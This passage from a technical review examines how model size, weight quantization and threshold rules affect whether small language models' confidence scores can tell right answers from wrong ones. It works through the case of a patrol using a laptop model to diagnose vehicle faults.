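Above 2 billion parameters, the trend varies by family. Qwen's AUROC on ARC rose from 0.554 at 3 billion to 0.655 at 14 billion. Llama's barely moved, from 0.533 at 3 billion to 0.538 at 8 billion. Between 4 and 12 billion, Gemma's fell from 0.544 to 0.509 on ARC but rose from 0.527 to 0.640 on TruthfulQA. The strongest models made few mistakes on ARC (about 104 for Qwen2.5 14B), so their AUROCs there are less precise than you would expect from 1,271 questions.

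The wording of the prompt also mattered. Shen reran three models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt, and their AUROCs were all between 0.54 and 0.58. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 1B had scored 0.489 and Qwen2.5 14B 0.629. Rewording raised the small model's score and lowered the large one's by about 0.05 each, which removed most of the larger model's advantage in ranking answers. Severe overconfidence persisted with the new prompt.

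### A 3-billion-parameter model against GPT-4.1

The main evidence against the common view comes from Kapikiran and colleagues, who measured internal confidence. They gave five models open questions from TruthfulQA, the academic test MMLU and Indian medical entrance exams. The models ranged from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size is not public. They scored confidence in nine ways. One was P(True) on a single answer, and the other eight used four sampled answers. They call their metric calibration, but it is AUROC, which measures discrimination.

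Accuracy fell steeply with size. On the medical questions it was about 45% for GPT-4.1 and 19% for Ministral. AUROC did not follow.

| Model | P(True), TruthfulQA | P(True), academic | P(True), medical | Best of nine, TruthfulQA | Best of nine, academic | Best of nine, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
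| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The paper bases its conclusion on the best of nine methods for each model and test, chosen using the same questions on which it reports the scores. Random variation alone would make the best of nine look better than it is, and a patrol has to choose its method before it leaves. Ministral got only about 190 of the 1,000 medical questions right, so its best AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, even before allowing for the selection.

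The full results allow a fairer comparison of the two models, one method at a time. Ministral had the higher AUROC in 20 of the 27 combinations of method and test: all nine on the academic questions, seven on the medical ones and four on TruthfulQA. The result therefore does not come from picking the best method afterwards. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC with all five methods that ask the model whether a particular answer is sound. A small model that has learned a popular misconception will probably endorse it when asked to check.

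A harder problem is that every model came from a different family, with different training, which can matter a lot. GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was no better than chance on any of the three tests, while a model with less than a tenth of its parameters reached 0.66 to 0.73. The study can show that size is a poor guide to discrimination, but with five models that differ in so many ways, it cannot rule out an effect of size.

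Marking the answers is another source of error. GPT-OSS-120B judged which answers were right, including its own. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first versions of the paper, the marking program missed 53% of one model's right answers, often because they were inside longer sentences. Correcting the program raised Mistral 7B's measured accuracy by 13 points and moved the model from first to third place for how informative its confidence was.

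A high AUROC can also come from recognizing hard questions rather than judging the answers. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on question difficulty, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. This effect may raise Ministral's AUROC if the questions it gets wrong are often far too hard for it, whereas the questions GPT-4.1 gets wrong may be closer in difficulty to those it gets right. Such a score would still help a patrol decide which questions to take elsewhere, but it could not help them choose between two answers to the same question, such as whether a leaking gasket or a cracked cylinder head caused a fault.

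Even if Ministral ranks its answers as well as it appears to, a larger share of the answers it shows would be wrong than for GPT-4.1. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to pass half of the right answers. Based on each model's best medical results, Ministral would show about 9 right answers and 15 wrong ones per hundred questions. GPT-4.1 would show about 23 right and 15 wrong, despite its lower AUROC. Roughly 60% of the answers shown by Ministral would be wrong, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1.

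### Three sizes from one family

Comparing models from one family removes much of the difference in training. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained separately on the same text. The researchers tuned each model for two tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the paraphrase task, whether two questions mean the same thing. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the label it chooses.

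| Model | Inference accuracy | Inference confidence | Inference ECE | Paraphrase accuracy | Paraphrase confidence | Paraphrase ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 |

The smallest model has the lowest ECE on the inference task, and the largest has the lowest on the paraphrase task. All three models were underconfident on inference, but as size decreased, accuracy fell and average confidence rose, so the two were nearly equal at 7 billion parameters. On paraphrase, the largest model's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the two smaller models were slightly overconfident. In both tasks, ECE is close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a low value may reflect only that these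 two averages coincide.

The 7-billion-parameter model had a worse Brier score than the largest one on both tasks, partly because it was less accurate. Rai and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show which size ranked its answers best. They also tested a family of older language models, in which smaller models mostly had lower ECE, and a family of image models, in which the largest model had the worst calibration and the middle one the best.

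They also asked the Llama models to state their confidence, and size had a clear effect. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gave an average confidence of about 99% on both tasks, about 10 to 13 points above their accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 89.8% on inference and 93.8% on paraphrase, within two points of its accuracy. Shen's finding that larger models do not hedge more may therefore hold only up to a certain size, well above what a laptop in a truck is likely to run.

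These results come from models tuned on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the task they were tested on. An army is unlikely to have that many labelled vehicle faults, and without them the internal scores could be much less well calibrated.

### Can a small model find its limits more easily?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that small models may have an advantage in judging their own answers. Asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows none of the language can say that it doesn't know the answer, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how sure it is. According to the post, calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

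*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, supports the last point with an extreme case. A model with no knowledge of a language can meet the paper's calibration condition by giving every possible text the same probability. (The condition is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.) On a test with four options, the equivalent model would give each option 25%. Like Model A in the first section, it would be well calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5.

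The argument shows that a small model can be calibrated, and that a model need not be overconfident just because it lacks knowledge. But telling its right answers from its wrong ones takes some knowledge of the subject, and the argument does not show that a small model can do this.

Small models also don't seem to use this opportunity to identify their limits. On ARC, Gemma 3 1B did no better than guessing, so it was about as ignorant as the model in the Māori example. Its ECE of 0.687 implies an average stated confidence of around 0.94. A model that identified its limits easily would have stated a confidence of about 0.25 or declined to answer.

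Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on them reward guessing. On a set of short factual questions reported in the OpenAI post, the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but training is more likely than size to explain why two models with nearly the same accuracy declined at such different rates.

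The example also describes a rare situation. For a patrol, the nearest equivalent would be a captured vehicle of a kind absent from the training data, with labels in a script the model cannot read. The model would know something about the subject of most questions. It may know how diesel engines overheat but not the temperature limit of a particular engine, and it can easily produce a plausible figure. This is like knowing some Māori, and a small model may be in this position on a great many subjects.

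Kapikiran and colleagues' medical results are at least consistent with the argument, because Ministral ranked its answers well on a test where it got four out of five wrong. Their data cannot show whether it ranked them well because its ignorance was easy to detect.

### Where size makes a difference

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different confidence scores. Xia and colleagues report averages for two such scores over the same models and questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.84 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the difference was much smaller, 0.64 against 0.68. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 on trivia questions in Cacioli's four models, while stated confidence had 0.52 to 0.58 in Shen's two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Those two studies used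 different kinds of questions, so the choice of score explains only part of the gap between them. Still, a patrol may gain more by reading the token probabilities of its current model than by carrying a larger one and asking how sure it is.

Models of almost the same size also differ in how well they judge their own answers. Cacioli's most accurate model, Gemma 2 9B, got 62.7% of the trivia questions right but had the lowest AUROC, 0.760. The least accurate, the base version of Llama 3 8B, got 47.8% right and had the highest, 0.847. This inverse pattern is not dependable, because on a second set of questions the models' accuracy was unrelated to how informative their confidence was. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, which is more discouraging for a truck with a hot engine.

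The choice between ECE and AUROC can also reverse the verdict on size, as it did for the three related models in *Chinese Decision*.

Smaller instruction-tuned models are usually more overconfident when they state their confidence as a number, because they are wrong more often but give nearly the same numbers as larger models. Marked questions from the right subject can correct most of this overconfidence. Below about 2 billion parameters, the stated number also does little or nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Between 3 and 14 billion parameters, no steady relation has emerged between a model's size and how well its internal scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Model family, question type and scoring method all seem to matter more. Below 3 billion, there is too little evidence on internal scores in instruction-tuned models to say whether size matters.

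If the laptop can hold either a 3-billion or a 14-billion-parameter model, the better reason to choose the larger one is that it will get more questions right. Only testing both models in the form in which they will run can show whether the larger one also gives better warnings. Shen's and Cacioli's models all had their weights rounded to save memory, so their results reflect both small size and lost numerical precision. Neither study measured how much of the damage came from the rounding.

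## What does quantization do to a model's confidence?

Quantization rounds a model's weights to store them in fewer bits, which lets a patrol's laptop hold a larger model. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 13 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, 7 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. Most tests of quantized models measure how rounding affects accuracy, but a patrol also depends on the confidence score, which can get worse even when accuracy doesn't drop.

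### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, split the weights into groups of 64 and calculated a separate step size for each group. For b bits, the step is

s = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The software divides each weight by a scale factor, s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by s.

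With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so a group whose largest weight is 0.7 has a step of 0.1. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0 and contributes nothing to the calculation. Here are four invented weights from such a group at several precisions.

| Original weight | 8 bits (step 0.0055) | 6 bits (step 0.023) | 4 bits (step 0.1) | 3 bits (step 0.233) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
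| −0.52 | −0.518 | −0.519 | −0.5 | −0.467 |
| 0.34 | 0.342 | 0.339 | 0.3 | 0.233 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller of the two models that Khan and colleagues tested, rounding turned 0.9% of the weights into zeros at 8 bits, 3.6% at 6 bits, 15.8% at 4 bits and 35.3% at 3 bits.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the 0.7 had been 1.4, the step at 4 bits would have been 0.2. Smaller groups limit this damage but take more memory, because the software stores a step for each group. With groups of 64, the stored steps add a quarter of a bit per weight.

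Other methods do less damage at 3 and 4 bits. The widely used GPTQ method runs sample text through the model and chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output on that text changes as little as possible. NF4 places more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie.

### How a small error changes an answer

Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. If every input to the four weights in the table were 1, the sum would be 0.56 with the original weights and 0.50 with the 4-bit weights. Such errors pass through the layers and shift the scores of the possible answers.

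Suppose the model scores two possible causes of a fault, giving 2.00 to a leaking gasket and 1.95 to a cracked cylinder head. These scores convert to probabilities of 51% and 49%. If rounding lowers the gasket's score by 0.06, the model's answer changes to the cylinder head. If the cylinder head had scored 0, the gasket's probability would have been 88%, and the same error would have lowered it only to 87%.

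Quantization can more easily change a model's answer when the top two scores are close. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) proves that the top answer cannot change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures the effect on individual tokens in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When the top two scores were close, the alterations narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it. The share of tokens where the model's first choice changed was also close to the average share of probability that moved between tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a copy that moves 5% of the probability will typically change about 5% of its choices.

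Quantization can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model's probabilities for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.65, the laptop would withhold the answer before quantization and show it afterwards, even though the answer is no more likely to be right.

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) reports that reducing models to 4 bits with GPTQ shifted confidence most on questions where the original model had been least confident. The models had 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a text, the average probability that LLaMA 7B gave to the correct ending fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, while its average confidence in the ending it chose fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%.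 Calibration error generally rose, but on a set of yes/no questions it fell for the smallest model in each of two families.

### From 16 bits down to 3

Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 1,200 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. They showed each question with its options in eight different orders. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters.

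| Model | Bits | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16 | 0.68 | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 | 0.67 | 48.7% | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6 | 0.68 | 51.2% | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4 | 0.68 | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 0.77 | 25.4% | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16 | 0.91 | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 0.91 | 67.0% | 0.240 | 0.778 |
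| Qwen3 1.7B | 6 | 0.93 | 68.3% | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 0.90 | 61.8% | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 0.62 | 26.6% | 0.351 | 0.495 |

At 8 bits both models lost less than one point of accuracy. Quantizing to 6 bits did no measurable harm, and accuracy rose slightly, which the researchers could not explain. At 4 bits the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy with no drop in average confidence, so its ECE nearly doubled. Its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.56, which is close to chance. At 3 bits its answers were no better than guesses, and its confidence was higher than before.

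The position of the options probably explains much of this. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose option A 78% of the time, whatever its content, so a high probability for "A" is weak evidence about the content of the answer. Averaging over reordered options, which a later section covers, partly corrects this. The 1.7-billion-parameter model developed a much weaker position bias, choosing its most frequent letter 37% of the time, and kept most of its accuracy and discrimination.

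Large enough quantization errors can change confident answers as well as close ones. On the questions where the original 0.6-billion-parameter model most clearly favoured one option, reordering the options almost never changed its answer. With 4-bit weights, two orderings of the same one of these questions produced different answers about half the time.

A patrol that asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model 100 questions would see roughly 25 right answers and 12 wrong ones at 16 bits, and roughly 18 right and 27 wrong at 4 bits. This estimate assumes that confidence scores follow bell curves and that the threshold passes half of the right answers, as in the comparison of Ministral with GPT-4.1.

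Recalibration could lower the 4-bit model's ECE but not repair its AUROC. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) reports that recalibration cut the same model's ECE from 0.181 to 0.032 at 8 bits, where the scores still rank answers reasonably well.

Khan and T used 8,398 questions and a slightly different way of rounding, and compared individual answers as well as averages. At 6 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was as accurate as at 8 bits, but 15.8% of its answers were different. The right answers it lost and gained nearly cancelled out. At 5 bits, 32.4% of its answers had changed and accuracy had fallen by about two points. At 4 bits, 50.6% of its answers had changed. For the larger model, 9.8% of answers changed at 6 bits and 18.5% at 5 bits. An army that has checked a model's answers to a list of repair questions at 16 bits would therefore have to check them again on the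 quantized version installed in the truck.

Khan and T found almost no benefit from running a second, coarser copy of the model and treating disagreement between the copies as a warning, which might work if unsure answers change most easily. For the smaller model, the best disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for a score based on how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its own probabilities, which requires no second copy. The two scores were highly correlated, so the second copy added little information. With a 3-bit copy, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, because a nearly random copy disagreed most with the confident answers.

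Both studies simulated the simplest form of quantization on two very small models of one family. GPTQ and similar methods should do better at 4 bits, and larger models usually tolerate rounding better. The collapse at 4 bits is therefore a warning about crude rounding in the smallest models. The results at 6 and 8 bits are more reassuring because even this crude method did little harm.

### A vision model that kept its accuracy and lost its warning

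A larger model quantized to 4 bits with a better quantizer can keep its accuracy while its confidence score becomes less reliable. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images, on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish. Each photograph appeared clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels each, giving 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. Ferdous used NF4 for the 4-bit versions and measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

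| Model | Accuracy | Replies with a usable stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B at 16 bits | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B at 4 bits | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B at 4 bits | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Quantizing the 2-billion-parameter model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A buyer who checked only accuracy and ECE would have missed the drop in AUROC, because ECE stayed between 0.01 and 0.07 for every model and both kinds of confidence.

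At 4 bits, the smaller model also stopped following the reply format, often giving just the name of the dish. More than a third of its replies had no stated confidence, so the software would have no score for those questions, as with Llama 3.2 1B in Shen's tests. The AUROC of the smaller model's stated confidence rose slightly, but it was calculated on a different and smaller set of replies.

The change of format may account for part of the drop in internal AUROC. The prompt required the word "Answer" before the name of the dish. When a reply skips this word, the first token of the name can get a low score because "Answer" takes some of the probability, even if the model gives other dishes almost none. Mixing such replies with correctly formatted ones would make the ranking worse.

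The models also made few errors. The accuracy figures imply about 182 wrong answers for the first model, 213 for the second and 124 for the third, all on versions of the same 100 photographs. The 7-billion-parameter model made six or seven errors in a typical condition, so a single misranked error could noticeably change the AUROC. Ferdous could not calculate AUROC for conditions with almost no errors and left them out of the average. The fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain. The study also had no 16-bit run of the 7-billion-parameter model, so it cannot show the effect of 4-bit quantization at that size.

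### Where the damage is small

Milder quantization of a larger model did much less harm in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in a format that uses between 5 and 6 bits per weight, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. He calculated AUROC and the M-ratio for each of four subjects. The M-ratio allows for task difficulty by dividing a measure of how informative the confidence is by a measure of how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence is as informative as that performance would allow.

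| Subject | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at 5–6 bits | M-ratio at 16 bits | M-ratio at 5–6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The simple average of the four AUROCs fell only from 0.666 to 0.657, and the subjects kept the same order. By M-ratio, however, arts went from the best subject to the worst. Cacioli attributes this to the ratio's denominator, which changed because quantization affected the model's performance by different amounts in different subjects. But the numerator for arts also fell substantially, from 0.86 to 0.54, so the denominator was not the only cause.

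Cacioli used M-ratios from the quantized model to decide that science needed extra training, but then trained and tested the model at 16 bits, where science already had one of the better M-ratios. The training did not help. With AUROC, Cacioli would have chosen science at both precisions.

The stable order of the AUROCs is weaker evidence than it seems. History and geography were only 0.004 apart at 16 bits, and the model sampled its answers, so two runs at the same precision would also have differed somewhat. Still, these results show no losses like those that Khan and colleagues or Ferdous found at 4 bits.

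Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization had mostly small effects on calibration, even at 4 bits. They compared models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters at 4, 8 and 16 bits on five sets of questions. Calibration error stayed the same or rose for the Qwen models, tended to fall for Mistral 7B, and rose in some cases and fell in others for Llama 2 7B at 4 bits. They concluded that the changes were too small to make quantized models unreliable.

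Some of their individual results are less comforting. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B's accuracy at recognizing toxic comments fell by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. Phi-2's accuracy on film reviews fell by 17% at 8 bits, a level usually considered safe. More importantly for a patrol, they measured calibration but not how well confidence ranked the answers. Ferdous's 2-billion-parameter model would also have looked fine on a calibration test.

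Quantization can improve calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs at 8 bits had a lower ECE than the original model, and 8.5% had higher accuracy as well. The effect depended on the original model's training data and on the quantization method. Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49% for models trained on unfiltered web data. Quantization with further training lowered ECE by 5% overall, but simply rounding both the image and text parts of the model nearly doubled it.

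These models are CLIP-style classifiers, which match an image to a label from a list and cannot write an answer, so the result may not carry over to a model that answers a soldier's questions. A lower ECE also does not show that confidence scores were better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

In the broadest count for language models, Yang and colleagues tested eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Depending on the method, 4-bit quantization made ECE worse in 58 to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set. Quantization therefore worsened calibration more often than not, but the number of bits alone is not enough to predict its effect on a particular model.

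### Choosing the sample text to preserve doubt

Yang and colleagues tried to control quantization's effect on confidence by changing the sample text that GPTQ uses. Developers usually take this text from an encyclopedia or the web, and it may contain few of the close choices where rounding errors matter most. The team's method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization, adds questions that the original model is unsure about.

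The original model first answers a pool of 1,024 questions, half of them science questions and half about whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Each question gets a doubt score:

doubt = 1 − (probability of the top option − probability of the next option)

A question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 gets a doubt score of 0.98, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 gets 0.10. The main version combines the 96 highest-scoring questions with 32 samples of ordinary text or randomly chosen questions. GPTQ then runs as usual on these 128 samples, so the finished model is no larger or slower than any other GPTQ model.

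The method worked best for deciding whether a passage contains the answer, which a patrol's model would have to do with a page from a repair manual. With encyclopedia text, the 4-bit models agreed with the original on 74.5% of these decisions, and with the doubtful questions, they agreed on 85.0%. But randomly chosen questions already gave 82.7%, so much of the gain came simply from using questions.

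On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, the same mixture did worse than several simpler recipes. The model quantized with it gave the same answers as the original 81.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for NF4, which uses no sample text. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the sample text to suit the decisions they most need to preserve.

The method is designed to copy the original model's behaviour, including its faults. If the 16-bit model is confidently wrong about coolant temperatures, a faithful 4-bit copy will be too. The method also did not make good calibration more common. ECE was worse than the original's in 62.5% of the combinations, compared with 58.3% with encyclopedia text. The method can keep a good confidence score from deteriorating in the kind of decision it was built for, but an army would still need to check that score against whether the model's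 answers were correct.

### More parameters or more bits?

An army with a fixed amount of memory can use either a larger model at lower precision or a smaller one at higher precision. Ferdous recommends the larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was more accurate than a 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and had a slightly higher internal AUROC (0.98 against 0.95), although the weights of each take up roughly 4 gigabytes. Ferdous compared them on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which could also have held the larger model at 8 bits, but did not test that version.

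Khan and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for text. They left the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, at 16 bits. With these included, the 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The larger model was more accurate (61.8% against 49.4%) and had a higher AUROC (0.750 against 0.687). Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would show about 31 right answers and 6 wrong ones per hundred questions, against 25 and 12 for the smaller model. Its ECE was worse (0.284 against 0.182), but recalibration can correct much of that.

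The advantage disappears if the rounding is too coarse. At 3 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also fits in about 1.2 gigabytes but did no better than guessing. The smaller model kept its full accuracy and AUROC at 6 bits, while using little more than half the memory it needs at 16 bits.

How far a model can safely be quantized depends on its size and on the method. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for the smallest published 2-bit versions of three Qwen3 models. The model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 1.0 out of 100, the one with 8 billion scored 35.2, and the one with 14 billion scored 85.2. Further training at 2 bits raised these scores to 73.0, 92.2 and 94.8. Even so, the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 8 bits scored 76.0, higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter model after the further 2-bit training.

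*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) calculates that the best use of 8 gigabytes is a very large model at 2 bits or fewer, provided the model is trained for low precision. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) finds that the best precision depends on the task and the model's size, and that 4 bits can damage mathematical reasoning. These three studies concern accuracy or capacity, and Ferdous's 2-billion-parameter model shows that good accuracy does not guarantee a usable confidence score.

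For a patrol, the best starting point is the largest model that fits at about 4 bits with a good quantizer. Below about 2 billion parameters, 6 or 8 bits is safer, and anything under 4 bits needs special training and a test of its confidence scores. With 8 gigabytes free for weights, the likely candidates are a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The results above favour the larger model, but they come from smaller models than these, so the army would need to test both. The army should also set the threshold using the quantized model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that when the threshold was set this way, error rates stayed below the chosen limit at every precision. The share of questions answered was more sensitive to the rounding.

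## How is the threshold for answering set?

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what happens to a question the model declines. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of guessing. The same rule works for a language model that may decline a question.

### Chow's rule

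Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention costs A, all in the same unit. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the two choices have these expected costs:

answering: (1 − p) × L

abstaining: A

Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × L < A, which rearranges to

p > 1 − A/L

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If abstaining costs at least as much as being wrong, the model should always answer.

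For the patrol with the hot truck, suppose that waiting for an analyst has a loss of 1 and acting on a wrong answer has a loss of 20. While the link is up, A = 1 and the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. When the link is down and nobody present knows the truck, the patrol has to guess if the model declines to answer. If guessing has a loss of 8, then A = 8 and the threshold is 1 − 8/20, or 60%.

An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking the analyst has a loss of 1 and going without help has a loss of 8, so the laptop should withhold the answer when it can reach the analyst and show it when it can't. Losing the link therefore makes it rational to answer on weaker evidence, because the alternative is worse, even though the answer is no more reliable than before.

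Losing the link may also make errors more harmful, because a patrol that ruins its engine can't call for recovery. If L rises to 40 while A is 8, the threshold is 80%, and if L rises to 160, the threshold returns to 95%. The threshold falls only if the harm from abstaining grows by a larger factor than the harm from an error.

Costs also differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies by case. The laptop could use a stricter threshold for the tightening torque of a wheel bolt than for the name of a spare part, and switch to a second set of thresholds when the radio link drops.

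Some studies reward right answers as well as penalizing wrong ones. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and withholding an answer never loses any. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's rule with A = 1 and L = 1 + λ. Setting λ = 19 gives the patrol's 95% threshold, and λ = 1.5 gives its 60% threshold.

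Stating a threshold in the prompt has as little effect on small models as stating a penalty, as described earlier. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found eleven frontier models just as insensitive to stated penalties. Software outside the model therefore has to apply the threshold.

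### Risk-coverage curves

An army may struggle to measure an engine and a ten-minute delay in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two goals that don't require a common unit. One is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, and the other is to make the fewest errors while answering at least a given share of questions. They prove that both goals lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and sometimes has to choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off.

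A risk-coverage curve shows, for every possible confidence cut-off, the share of questions the model would answer (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (selective risk). To draw one, evaluators sort questions with known answers from most to least confident, then add them one at a time, plotting both values at each step. The curve starts low and rises if the confidence score is informative, and is roughly flat if it isn't.

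*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports points on this curve for two 7-billion-parameter models quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-English model Jais. The models answered 2,816 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and the questions are ranked by the gap between the scores of the top two options. The last two columns apply the patrol's costs to Qwen's results, per hundred questions.

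| Coverage | Jais error rate | Qwen error rate | Qwen cost, link up | Qwen cost, link down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 100 | 800 |
| 20% | 44.8% | 9.8% | 119 | 679 |
| 40% | 55.1% | 21.7% | 234 | 654 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 30.8% | 410 | 690 |
| 80% | 61.5% | 38.6% | 638 | 778 |
| 100% | 63.1% | 43.9% | 878 | 878 |

When the link is up, the best of these options is to send every question to the analyst, although a stricter cut-off within Qwen's top fifth might do slightly better. When the link is down, the best option is to answer the 40% of questions on which Qwen is most confident. This agrees with Chow's rule, because about 34% of Qwen's answers are wrong in the second fifth of the questions, below the rule's 40% limit, and about 49% are wrong in the third fifth.

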